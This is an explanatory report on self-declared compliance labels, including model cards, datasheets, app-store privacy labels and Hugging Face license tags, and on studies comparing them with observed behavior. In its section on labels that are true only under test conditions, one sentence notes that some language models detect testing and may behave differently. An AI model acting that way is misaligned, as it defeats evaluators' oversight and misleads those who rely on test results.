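# Self-declared compliance labels for AI systems and how well they predict behavior

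## What a self-declared label is and what it means for one to predict behavior

A self-declared compliance label is a statement about an AI system's properties that the system's developer or seller writes or attaches. It may be a single word on a download page, such as the name of a license, or a safety report of more than a hundred pages. People who did not build the system use the label to decide whether to buy it, build on it or allow it. They usually cannot look inside the system and rarely have time to test it properly, so they often rely on the label instead.

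One can measure how well a label predicts behavior by comparing the declared property with the observed property. The developer declares, for instance, that a model makes things up in no more than 3% of its answers. Someone else then tests the system, or reads the records it leaves, to find out how often it really does. The label predicts behavior if systems with the label have the declared property more often than systems in general.

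### Who writes the labels and who checks them

Two proposals from 2018 shaped many of the forms now in use. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposes that the makers of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, how others may use it and who maintains it. Answering these questions should make them think about what they are doing and give users enough information to choose well. Gebru and colleagues did not offer datasheets as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

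*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to trained models. A model card is a one- or two-page document in which a developer states a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, test results and limits. The paper recommended breaking down results by groups such as age and sex, because researchers had found uneven error rates in commercial face recognition only after companies had put the models into use. One example in the paper is a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. When it labels someone as smiling, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single overall figure would have hidden. Cards have since become common, but they are often short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had a card, with a median length of 238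 words.

A system card is a longer report that an AI company publishes with a model release, covering safety tests and the safeguards around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that these cards are hard to compare because companies choose different sections, metrics and risk categories. It also argues that most cards focus on the model and leave out the rest of the product people use, such as access controls, logging and rate limits.

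The remaining kinds differ mainly in how much work they require from the writer. A license tag is a short entry naming the terms on which others may use a model or dataset. Whoever uploads the files picks the tag, and most tags for permissive licenses come without the license text. A checklist is a list of steps that someone ticks to confirm they have done them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system's developer must give the reasoning as well as the results, so a reviewer can dispute each step.

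None of these forms except the safety case, which presupposes a reviewer, requires anyone outside the developer to check the text before it appears. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they thought it unlikely that standard formats could soon prevent misleading cards, whether deliberate or accidental. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

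The consequences of a wrong label depend mostly on laws outside the label itself. A datasheet includes a question about whether an erratum exists, and a model card has room for a contact address, but neither comes with a penalty. Companies' worries about liability still affect what they write. While drafting the datasheet questions, Gebru and colleagues found that product teams tended to avoid those on law and ethics when they were grouped in one section, so they split up the section. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about relevant facts. The EU's AI Act will change the consequences for some developers by making technical documentation a legal duty for high-risk systems.

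### Four ways a label can mislead

A label can be false from the day someone writes it, even if nobody lied. The Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, part of a guide to documenting machine learning, describes a team that writes that its system keeps no logs, unaware that another team further up the chain keeps them. The company then publishes a false statement for which it could be liable. Repeating the developer's measurement or asking the second team would reveal the error immediately.

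Other labels are true, but only under the conditions of the test. Mitchell and colleagues measured their smile detector on photographs of celebrities and at one decision threshold, the score above which the program reports a smile. At that setting, every type of error fell between 4% and 14%. Even if those figures are correct, someone with worse cameras, child subjects, or a different threshold could get different error rates. Some language models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Rerunning the developer's test would only confirm such a label, so one has to measure the system in use.

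An accurate label can also become wrong because something changes, a problem called drift. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of a model card that still reports a 3% hallucination rate after the rate in production has risen to 9%. The numbers are invented, but this kind of drift is ordinary. Mitchell and colleagues show a real case in which the program improved. The first version of a program for scoring toxic comments did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but its makers had largely fixed this by the fifth version, so anyone relying on the first version's results would have thought the later program worse than it was. Drift can also happen without a new model, such as when people start using the system somewhere else. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) includes this change, along with heavy retraining and new components, among its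 examples of events that would make an evaluation's findings obsolete, and proposes that every evaluation report list such events.

Finally, a label can be too vague to be wrong. The model card format lets developers define intended uses as broadly as they like, and the toxicity program's card first lists "a wide range of use cases", which no measurement could contradict. The same card also gives scores for each identity term, which anyone with the test sentences can recompute. Only statements of this second kind can be compared with behavior. Vagueness is also the easiest protection for a developer who fears liability, because it requires no change to the system.

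All four can happen without dishonesty, and a fix for one may not help with another. For example, fining developers for false statements would discourage some falsehoods but probably encourage vagueness.

### Completeness and accuracy

Most large studies of labels measure completeness, meaning how many of the expected fields a developer has filled in, because this requires only the label. Checking whether the entries are true requires access to the system and often a lot of money.

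*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how one can understand the model's outputs. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compiled 43 ethical requirements from guidelines and earlier frameworks and checked ten cards for each one. All ten explained the quality of the data, the process or the results. None explained how the developers keep the model accurate over time, so readers could not judge from those cards how soon the figures would become outdated.

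Staufer and colleagues show the limits of such scores. They rated 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 on each of nine components, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored lowest on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15) and what access they had to the system (0.35). The ratings measure only how thoroughly a report describes the work, so a report would get full marks for the review component if its writers stated that nobody had reviewed their methods and justified this.

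A developer can fill every field with wrong numbers and get a perfect completeness score, while one that publishes a single true and useful figure can score close to zero. Completeness and accuracy are still somewhat related. Staufer and colleagues point out that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the company reports it selectively, and a reader who doesn't know the test conditions cannot check a result at all. Completeness is better understood as a way to make results checkable than as a sign that they are correct. Claims have sometimes failed such checks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance of the same models in independent deployments.

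Even a fully completed form covers only what its designers chose to ask about. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, argues that documentation does more than describe a system, and that readers should examine the classification decisions built into it.

### Predictive value, with a worked example

The predictive value of a label is the share of systems carrying it that have the declared property, compared with the share among all systems. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 systems on the market store no user messages. A label saying so appears on 95% of those 700 systems and on 80% of the 300 that do store messages.

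| | Has the property | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the label | 665 | 240 | 905 |
| No label | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A buyer who picks a labeled system has a 73.5% chance (665 in 905) of getting the property, compared with 70% for a buyer who ignores labels and picks at random. The label adds only 3.5 percentage points, even though nearly every system with the property has the label and nearly three quarters of the labels are true.

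In general, let *p* be the share of all systems that have the property, *a* the share of those systems that carry the label, and *b* the share of the other systems that carry it. Then the chance that a labeled system has the property is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The ratio of *a* to *b*, here 0.95 to 0.80 or about 1.19, moves the result away from *p*. If *a* equals *b*, the label has no predictive value, however many of the labels are true. Lowering *b* makes a large difference. If only 10% of the systems that store messages carried the label, 695 systems would be labeled and 95.7% of them would have the property.

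The starting share also matters. If only 100 of the 1,000 systems had the property, a labeled system would have it 51% of the time, even with *b* at 10%. That is much higher than 10%, but a buyer who trusted the label would still be wrong about half the time. A label for a rare property therefore has to be much more selective than a label for a common one before anybody can rely on it.

In this example, a missing label is more informative than a label. Only 35 of the 95 unlabeled systems (37%) have the property, so a buyer has good reason to avoid them. But this helps only with unlabeled systems, which are fewer than one in ten.

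A study that measures only labeled systems can produce the 73.5% but not the 70% to compare it with, because the 70% also depends on unlabeled systems. Many labels give a number instead of the yes or no in this example. Researchers can then set a cut-off, such as a hallucination rate below 5%, and count as before, or they can check whether systems with better declared figures also do better when someone else measures them.

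### Ritualized compliance and the case for writing labels anyway

Fraud could explain why 80% of the systems that lack a property would carry the label for it. Sociologists offer a less dramatic explanation, ritualized compliance. Organizations often produce the required document or tick the required box without doing the activity it should record.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic account of how an organization's formal structure, meaning its departments, programs, policies and stated goals, can differ from the work people do each day. Organizations adopt many parts of this structure because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper, and adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. But the official rules are general and the work involves particular cases, so following the rules closely would often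 get in the way. Organizations usually respond by keeping the structure on display while the work proceeds independently of it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. To keep the two from conflicting, organizations make goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspection into ceremony. Meyer and Rowan give "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients" as an example of a goal that nobody can fail. Outsiders go along with this, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees take credentials at face value.

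Meyer and Rowan add that organizations in one industry tend to look alike on paper but differ widely in practice. In the worked example, this would mean that *a* and *b* are nearly equal. They expect decoupling in fields where outputs are hard to appraise, such as schooling. Where customers can easily judge an output, they gain rights of inspection, and efficiency often decides which organizations succeed. If so, a label about a file format should predict behavior better than one about fairness.

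Audits can also become ceremonial. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power describes how audits spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, and he traces the growth to political demands. If the demand is for visible checking, auditors can satisfy it without learning much, so an audit of a weak label may also be weak evidence of how the system behaves.

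*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems. Documentation was often missing in the studies from before 2023. It has since become more routine, and some employers now count it in performance reviews. Practitioners also say they struggle to keep documents current as models change, and some worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are much better evidence of what practitioners think of documentation than of whether the documents are true.

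The opposing view is that writing a label can itself improve the system. Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet to do this. They ask dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that a question about consent, for example, can still change how they collect it. For the same reason, they did not want the writing automated. Researchers have since worked on automating it, and *MetaGAI* (2026) is a benchmark for programs that generate model and data cards. A generated card might well be more complete and accurate than a hurried human one, but nobody will have reconsidered anything while writing it. Even Meyer and Rowan allow that labels might help. They argue that people who publicly commit to a ceremonial structure also commit to making things work behind the scenes, and that this may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. Gebru and colleagues' evidence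 of success was mainly adoption, with pilots at Microsoft, Google and IBM, but the ritual account also predicts adoption.

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes an AI startup with about ten people in development. The company held a certificate for its AI management system, but its governance existed mainly in the responsible officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely opened. In a 90-minute workshop, eight team members reviewed 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. They judged the value of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible" and rated formal risk management as high effort and low impact. They saw both as serving auditors. They were more receptive to the duty to keep logs, because the engineers already wanted a way to trace faults that customers reported. They installed a logging tool that both met the requirement and helped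 them trace faults.

This is one small firm whose products fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, and Jarvers was himself the governance officer, so it would be unwise to generalize much. Still, the split is a problem for anyone who relies on labels, because the team cared least about the documents written for outsiders. Outsiders could check those documents against logs like the ones the engineers wanted for themselves.

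## Privacy labels in app stores, checked against what apps send

The largest comparisons of labels with recorded behavior come from phone apps. Most apps are not AI systems, but their developers fill in a standard label about the data an app collects, and researchers can check it against a record of what the app sends. Developers are declaring plain facts that a program can check, which should make the labels more likely to be accurate. Meyer and Rowan's argument gives less reason for optimism, because it relies on customers being able to judge the output, and hardly anyone who installs an app can see what it sends.

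### What Apple asks developers to declare

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label when they submit a new app or an update. They first state whether they use data to track the user across other companies' apps and websites, link data to the user's identity, collect data without linking it, or collect nothing. If they collect data, they then pick from set lists of data items (such as device ID or precise location) and purposes (such as analytics or third-party advertising).

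Apple's rules for developers, *App privacy details on the App Store*, count data as collected only if they leave the device and the recipient keeps them longer than it takes to answer the request. An app that uses someone's location only on the phone can therefore truthfully declare that it does not collect location. Developers must also declare the data collected by any outside company whose code they have added to the app.

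Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* describes the labels as "self-reported by the developer", and the fine print on the first labels stated that Apple had not verified them. In January 2021, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler spot-checked apps and found more than a dozen with misleading or wrong labels, according to MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021). The game Satisfying Slime Simulator was labeled "No Data Collected" but sent his phone's advertising identifier to companies such as Facebook and Google. Apple replied that it routinely audits labels and can reject updates or remove apps.

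Fowler concluded that labels without a guarantee of accuracy are useless. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2021) disagreed, arguing that US regulators do not verify food labels either, and that the threat of penalties and bad publicity keeps most food companies accurate. That threat works only if someone is likely to notice a false label, which for apps means checking the data they send.

### How Lalaine compared labels with traffic

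*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic comparison of Apple's privacy labels with the data that apps send. The researchers downloaded 366,685 iPhone apps and ran 6,332 of them. Of these, 5,102 completed the test, and the rest crashed, mostly because they had defenses against monitoring.

Their program, also called Lalaine, installed each app on a jailbroken iPhone (one with Apple's restrictions removed) and tapped and swiped through its screens for three minutes. Meanwhile, it recorded the values that the operating system gave the app, such as the advertising identifier, and decrypted the app's network traffic. If a recorded value appeared in the traffic, the program counted that item as collected. Some data, such as an email address that a user types in, does not come from the operating system, so the program also searched the traffic for 197 keywords such as "blood_type".

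The program then inferred why the app sent each item. The researchers trained a classifier on traffic from 259 well-known apps, which they had matched by hand to the purposes on those apps' labels. The classifier used clues such as who owned the receiving server and which company's code made the request. When the researchers checked 1,000 of its later predictions, 94.3% were right.

Finally, the program compared the purposes on the label with the purposes it had inferred, and sorted the mismatches into three kinds.

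| Mismatch | What the label gives for an item the app sends | Apps | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected disclosure | No entry at all | 3,281 | 11,726 |
| Contrary disclosure | At least one purpose absent from the traffic, while omitting at least one that is present | 1,628 | 2,935 |
| Inadequate disclosure | Only some of the purposes, and no wrong ones | 677 | 1,347 |

Of the 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had at least one mismatch, and many had more than one kind. The result in the first row is the most reliable because it does not depend on guessing what the data is used for, and it covers 96% of the mislabeled apps. The program did not count it as a mismatch when a label declared too much.

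To test the program, four students explored 100 randomly chosen apps by hand, 81 of which worked. The students found mismatches in 64 apps, and the program found them in 49. Xiao and colleagues estimated that 89% of the mismatches the program reported were real (its precision) and that it found 61% of all the real ones (its recall). It missed many because it could not log in or reach every screen. The 67% figure is therefore probably too low for the apps they tested.

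However, some omissions may have been within Apple's rules, which exempt data that the recipient discards after answering the request. Traffic shows that data left the phone, but not whether the recipient kept them. The exemption probably explains few of the omissions involving advertising and analytics companies, which usually need to keep data to do their work.

### Why 67% is not the rate for the whole store

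Xiao and colleagues could run only about 600 apps a day, so they chose apps that gave some reason for suspicion. They drew one sample of 3,668 from apps whose code requests sensitive data from the operating system. A second sample of 871 came from apps whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies, and a third of 417 came from apps with both signs. They left out apps with neither sign, which made up more than half of the collection according to the paper's breakdown.

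Disagreement with the privacy policy does not seem to have raised the rate of omissions. The program found omissions in about 64% of the first sample, 50% of the second and 57% of the third. These figures are approximate because the samples add up to slightly fewer than 5,102 apps. If the selection inflated the result, it was more likely because most of the tested apps handled sensitive data and so had more to declare.

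As a rough lower bound, about 29% of the 366,685 apps had an omission that the program could detect, if the samples represent their groups and apps with neither sign are counted as having no omissions. The real figure is probably higher, but the study cannot show by how much.

### Errors inherited from third-party code

Most apps contain software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of ready-made code that other companies supply for purposes such as advertising, analytics and notifications. An SDK may send data to its maker even if the app's developer wrote no code to send it. In games, 97% of the data missing from labels went to third parties.

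Some SDK vendors publish guides telling developers what to declare. Xiao and colleagues found guides for 18 of the 30 most popular SDKs and compared them with the traffic. Nine guides were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was too vague to use. The guide for Flurry, an analytics SDK, did not mention location, but Flurry collected precise location from 76 apps. AppsFlyer's guide declared only coarse location, but its SDK sent exact coordinates. Facebook's guide stated only that Facebook "may" receive various data, and 694 of the 908 apps containing its SDK did not declare what the SDK collected. A careful developer who followed such a guide would publish a false label. Someone building an AI system can similarly inherit a wrong license tag from a dataset.

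Developers' ignorance of third-party code cannot explain every case. OneSignal, a notification service, receives the information that a developer's own code passes to it. A labor union's app sent OneSignal members' social security numbers without declaring this on its label. Other labels came from companies that build apps for clients. One of these companies, Appy Pie, built 15 of the mislabeled apps, all labeled as collecting no data.

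### Google's label and the case for error over deceit

Google introduced a similar label for Android apps, the Data safety section, in 2022. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023) found it on only 46.8% of apps in May 2023, ten months after the deadline. *KeyDroid* (2025) reports that the share had risen significantly by March 2024 but was still well short of what Google requires.

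Khandelwal and colleagues examined 15,000 popular apps whose developers declared that they shared no data, and found that 42% contained at least one advertising or analytics library. This is weaker evidence than observed traffic, because an app can contain a library that it never uses. The researchers also cite earlier work in which most apps contained a library that collects sensitive information. If that is right, the declaration may be somewhat informative, since 58% of the apps that made it had no advertising or analytics library. But the samples and definitions differ too much to calculate a predictive value.

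Google's label also helps distinguish error from deceit, because a developer who wants to deceive users would declare too little, while a confused one might declare too little or too much. Khandelwal and colleagues emailed developers and analyzed 225 of the replies. Among those who wrote that they did not collect data, 41% had declared on their labels that they did. Some developers overstated on purpose because they believed that Google penalizes only omissions. One developer whose app collected nothing declared collection because Google would not otherwise publish the app.

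In *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?*, Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden (2024) compared 20 apps' labels with their code and also found both under-reporting and over-reporting. They judged that Signal's developers had declared too little and Instagram's too much. However, they counted any data an app reads or has permission to read as collected, whereas Google does not count data that stay on the phone, so some of what they judged to be under-reporting may be correct under Google's definition.

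Many of the errors seem to come from confusion and a wish to get the form accepted, but deceit is also possible, and some cases look suspicious. Xiao and colleagues found 347 developers who said their apps used data for "app functionality", a purpose that sounds more acceptable to users, when the apps used it for advertising. They also found 169 apps that passed sensitive data through the phone's browser, where Apple's disclosure rule may not apply. No study here measures how many false labels are deliberate. Deliberate or not, false labels mislead users who rely on them, but better guides would help only the developers who are trying to label their apps correctly.

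### Labels that stay the same

Apple tells developers to update their labels when their practices change. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2022) covers 50 snapshots of about 1.6 million apps, taken between July 2021 and October 2022. By the end, more than 1.1 million apps had labels, but only 18,698 had changed any of the top-level entries, such as "Data Not Collected". The researchers suggest that developers set the label once and then leave it alone.

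The first label therefore matters most, and whether it was required seems to have affected what developers declared. Among existing apps, 50% of those whose developers had to add a label to release an update declared that they collected no data, compared with 42% of those whose developers added one voluntarily. This fits the idea of ritualized compliance, though the two groups may also have contained different kinds of apps.

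Balash and colleagues did not test whether the apps had changed, so an unchanged label is not necessarily out of date. In some of their cases, though, the label was wrong from the day the developer published it, so later changes to the app do not explain the error. U-Haul, a truck rental company, takes bookings and payments through its app, but the app's label declared no data collection until May 2022, and the new label still omitted contact and payment details. First Command Bank replaced a detailed label with "Data Not Collected" in October 2021, with no visible change in what its app did.

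Android developers revised their labels much more often. Khandelwal and colleagues found that about 40% of apps changed their Data safety section at least once between June 2022 and May 2023. Around 45,000 apps went from declaring no collection to declaring some, and 44,000 went the other way. Because these two groups are nearly equal in size, the changes look more like developers learning the form, or guessing at it, than like apps changing what they collect.

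### Labels compared with privacy policies

Comparing a label with the same app's privacy policy takes much less work than running the app. Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty is the Best Policy*, used language models to extract declared practices from the policies of 474,669 iPhone apps. Of the apps whose labels declared no data collection, 97% had a policy that contradicted the label.

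This figure does not mean that 97% of those labels were false, because a lawyer may write a policy broadly to cover everything a company might do. The researchers also estimated that 65% of the apps they evaluated may have used templates. Ali and colleagues stress that neither the label nor the policy can be treated as the truth about an app. The result also depends heavily on the program used to analyze the policy. Xiao and colleagues used one that flagged a disagreement in only 2,029 of 161,262 apps that ask for sensitive data.

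Newer comparisons agree with Ali and colleagues. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), a study of Spanish apps, found at least one inconsistency between the privacy policy and Google's label in 1,451 apps (70.8%), usually because the policy disclosed more. A wish to hide advertising doesn't easily explain why the rate was higher for public sector apps (79.7%) than for popular commercial ones (68.3%). *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores, in which 60% reported different practices on Apple's and Google's labels. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because the two versions of an app can contain different code and the stores use different definitions.

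### A newer traffic test, on Apple's headset

In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) ran 324 free apps for 20 minutes each on the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's surroundings, and recorded the network traffic. Apple does not let outside programs control the headset, so they put it on a dummy head, moved its cursor over Bluetooth and pressed its buttons with small motors.

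The researchers found at least one undisclosed or wrongly disclosed data flow in 188 apps, or 58% of all those tested and 76% of the 247 that sent any traffic. They did not select apps for signs of inconsistency, so 58% is a better estimate for this small store's free apps than 67% is for the iPhone store. The 58% figure also covers privacy policies and another declaration, the privacy manifest, so the rate for labels alone may be lower. Labels accounted for 1,785 of the violations. In 658 of these, the developer had declared that the app did not collect the data it was sending.

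Since 2024, Apple has required apps to include a privacy manifest, a file that its review software can read. Only 84 of the 324 apps had one, and 23 of those 84 sent data to known tracking companies even though the developer had declared that the app did no tracking.

Some of the mismatch between labels and what apps send comes from how developers categorize data. Xiong and colleagues contacted the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies. Five developers argued that their labels already covered the data, and four had relied on what SDK vendors told them. One maintained that "usage data" covered a device ID, although Apple lists device IDs separately. Apple reproduced the researchers' findings.

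The researchers found no app sending raw recordings from the headset's sensors, such as its hand and eye trackers. The operating system handles most of these signals itself and gives apps only limited access, which protected users regardless of what developers had declared.

### Labels built from code

If many errors come from developers not knowing what their apps do, a program that reads the code should help. *Matcha* (Li, Cranor and colleagues, 2024) describes such a tool for Google's label. The tool finds the places where an app reads or sends user data and prompts the developer to confirm and describe each one. It also recognizes common SDKs and fills in what their makers disclose. It then uses the answers to generate a file that the developer can upload to Google.

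In a small test, 12 developers used Matcha on their own apps, and 11 produced a more accurate label than they had with Google's form. Matcha caught things they had forgotten and corrected misunderstandings of the form and of their own code. Participants also reported learning what their apps did with data, a benefit that Gebru and colleagues feared automation would remove from datasheets. Matcha keeps this benefit because developers still have to answer the questions.

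Code analysis cannot entirely replace the developer, because code on the phone does not show how long a company keeps data on its servers or who it passes the data to. Apple's and Google's labels cover both. In early trials, overconfident developers also rejected correct suggestions. Because Matcha takes its SDK entries from the vendors, it can repeat mistakes like those Xiao and colleagues found in 14 of 18 guides.

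Such tools might be most useful for labels that go out of date. *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025) points out that developers could use label generators to keep labels current as they change the code. Language models may make this easier. *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* (2026) combines them with code analysis to write short descriptions of what code does with personal data, and reports that these were as good as or better than the ones developers wrote. The evaluation relied on judgments by privacy experts and other language models, so it does not show how well the descriptions match what a running app sends.

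## License and dataset declarations on model-sharing sites

Many false privacy labels come from code that app developers took from other companies. AI developers borrow even more, often training an existing model further on datasets that other people collected. The existing model and each dataset can have their own licenses, so anyone building a product on the new model needs to know what went into it as well as what its own license allows. On Hugging Face, three tags give a model's license, parent model and training datasets.

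### How a model gets its tags

A model's page on Hugging Face displays its model card, a text file that begins with entries in a fixed format. Uploaders can type these entries or use a form. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* tells them to write "license" followed by "any valid license identifier", and there are similar entries for the training datasets and the base model, from which the uploaded model was derived. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* shows the entries for CamemBERT, a French language model: "fr" for the language, "mit" for the license and "oscar" for the dataset. Visitors can filter models by these entries.

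On Hugging Face, the model card and the parent tag are both optional, and the site does not verify the parent tag (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the tags of all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025 and found that only 29.6% named a parent and 7.1% named any training data.

### Tags without the license text

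Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let anyone use, change and redistribute a work, including for profit. People who redistribute it must pass on the license text and the owner's copyright notice, which is hard to do if the uploader never included them. Jewitt and colleagues call a permissive tag without these documents "permissive washing" and measured how common it is.

The researchers first traced chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. They began with the 148,729 models that had at least one "like", added those models' ancestors, and kept the 39,942 whose tags led to an identifiable dataset. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for each model's full name. Because a file can mention a model without using it, they analyzed the Python code and kept only applications with a command that loads the model. After they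 removed unpopular applications and incomplete chains, 124,278 chains remained, made up of 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

In 28,724 of these chains, all three items had a permissive tag (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). The researchers downloaded the files whose names suggested a license, a notice or a README, and ran ScanCode, a program that compares text with more than 32,000 license texts and variants. They counted a license text as present if ScanCode matched at least 90% of it, and a copyright notice as present if ScanCode found at least one statement naming an owner.

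| Permissively tagged items | Number | Have license text | Have copyright notice | Have both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The license text was missing from 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models. Unusual filenames explain little of this. When the researchers scanned every file in a sample of 1,089 repositories, they found that their filename search had completely missed the licenses in only 2.2% of models and 1.4% of datasets. Large organizations did no better than everyone else. Of 462 items from 15 of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, seven had both documents, and none of Google's 116 items included a license text.

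The gap between the two sites probably comes from their design. Programmers on GitHub usually put a license file in the main folder. Hugging Face puts the license in the card's tags, and an uploader who has filled in the tag may well think nothing more is needed. The result resembles ritual compliance, even if most uploaders mean what they declare.

Jewitt and colleagues then checked whether the copyright notices of the few datasets and models that had both documents reappeared further down the chain. The notice reappeared in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (27.59%) and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (5.75%). The first figure is based on very few cases. The second may overstate the problem, because an application can download a model from Hugging Face each time it runs. Its own files then contain no copy of the model, so it is less clear that they need the notice.

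The legal effect of a missing file is also unclear. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse may fall outside the license and leave the user without permission, but they are not lawyers and do not judge particular cases. A missing file also does not show that the owner would object. Someone who typed "mit" for their own model presumably wanted others to use it, and anyone can find the standard text elsewhere. The audit shows that the tag is a poor guide to whether the documents are there, but this does not establish whether the owner permits the use.

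### Following one model down the chain

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts sentences into numbers so that programs can compare their meanings. Its license tag is Apache-2.0, but its files do not include the license text. In a follow-up study, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) looked up the 21 training datasets declared on the model's card. Nine had no declared license, which by default leaves all rights with their creators. Three had share-alike licenses, which require anyone who adapts the work to keep the same terms. On GitHub, 1,656 applications use the model, and their developers would learn of the share-alike terms only by opening the datasets' own pages.

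The Apache-2.0 tag may be accurate. That depends partly on whether a dataset's license binds a model trained on the data, which courts have not settled. Even if the tag is accurate, it does not cover everything that went into the model.

Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains linking datasets to models and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared license, although this count includes vague entries such as "other", which may stand for real terms. When the dataset had no declared license, the model had one in 88.8% of chains. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of these cases, so clearer terms for a few widely used datasets would help a great deal.

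The researchers also examined the 87,639 chains in which every item had a recognized license. Permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, but each type of license with stricter obligations did so less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for example, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains. Copyleft licenses require derived works to use the same or compatible terms, yet 93.1% of the links from copyleft datasets to models led to a permissive tag. A model's permissive tag therefore gives almost no information about the data, because it appears this often regardless of the data's license.

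The figures for applications are harder to interpret because a developer may intend an MIT tag to cover only their own code, with the model remaining under its own terms. Even so, the tag can hide important restrictions on the model. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a license that prohibits certain uses, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a recognized license did not declare that type of license.

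*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found at least one license conflict in 52% of the chains it studied. It used a strict standard, under which even MIT and Apache-2.0 conflict because their patent and attribution terms differ. When the researchers reported 60 conflicts to developers, the developers confirmed 11 and fixed eight of them. This is some evidence that the conflicts are real, but too little to show that most of the 52% would matter to anyone involved.

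### Dataset tags compared with the creators' terms

For someone using a dataset, the most important test of a license tag is whether it matches the terms the creators chose. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. Annotators searched papers, code repositories and dataset pages for the creators' license, and sorted the licenses by whether they allowed commercial use. The researchers then compared the results with the licenses shown on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that lists research papers with their code and data.

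Hugging Face's license entry matched the annotators' category for 35% of the datasets and was too permissive for 27%. The 27% includes 217 datasets that had no license on Hugging Face although their creators had restricted their use, because the researchers treated a missing entry as more permissive than a restriction. For another 164, Hugging Face allowed commercial use although the annotators could find no license from the creators. Hugging Face contradicted a known restriction for only 124 datasets, about 7% of the total.

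The same counts show how well a tag allowing commercial use predicted the creators' permission.

| Site | Datasets tagged for commercial use | Creators' license allows it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 | 89% |
| GitHub | 519 | 349 | 67% |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 | 38% |
| All datasets, tagged or not | 1,858 | 856 | 46% |

On Hugging Face, a dataset tagged as allowing commercial use was less likely to have its creators' permission for that use than a dataset picked at random. The researchers argue that developers can often treat a dataset with no license as open to commercial use. Counting those datasets as usable raises the shares to 74% of tagged datasets and 77% of all datasets, so the tag still does not help identify usable ones. On Papers with Code, the same kind of tag was informative.

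On Hugging Face, tags that restricted use were much more reliable than tags that allowed it. Creators had restricted 93 (87%) of the 107 datasets tagged as non-commercial or academic-only, compared with 23% of all datasets. Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook the license on a project's code for a license on its data. Code licenses are usually permissive, so this mistake would often lead contributors to tag restricted data as permissive, but rarely the reverse.

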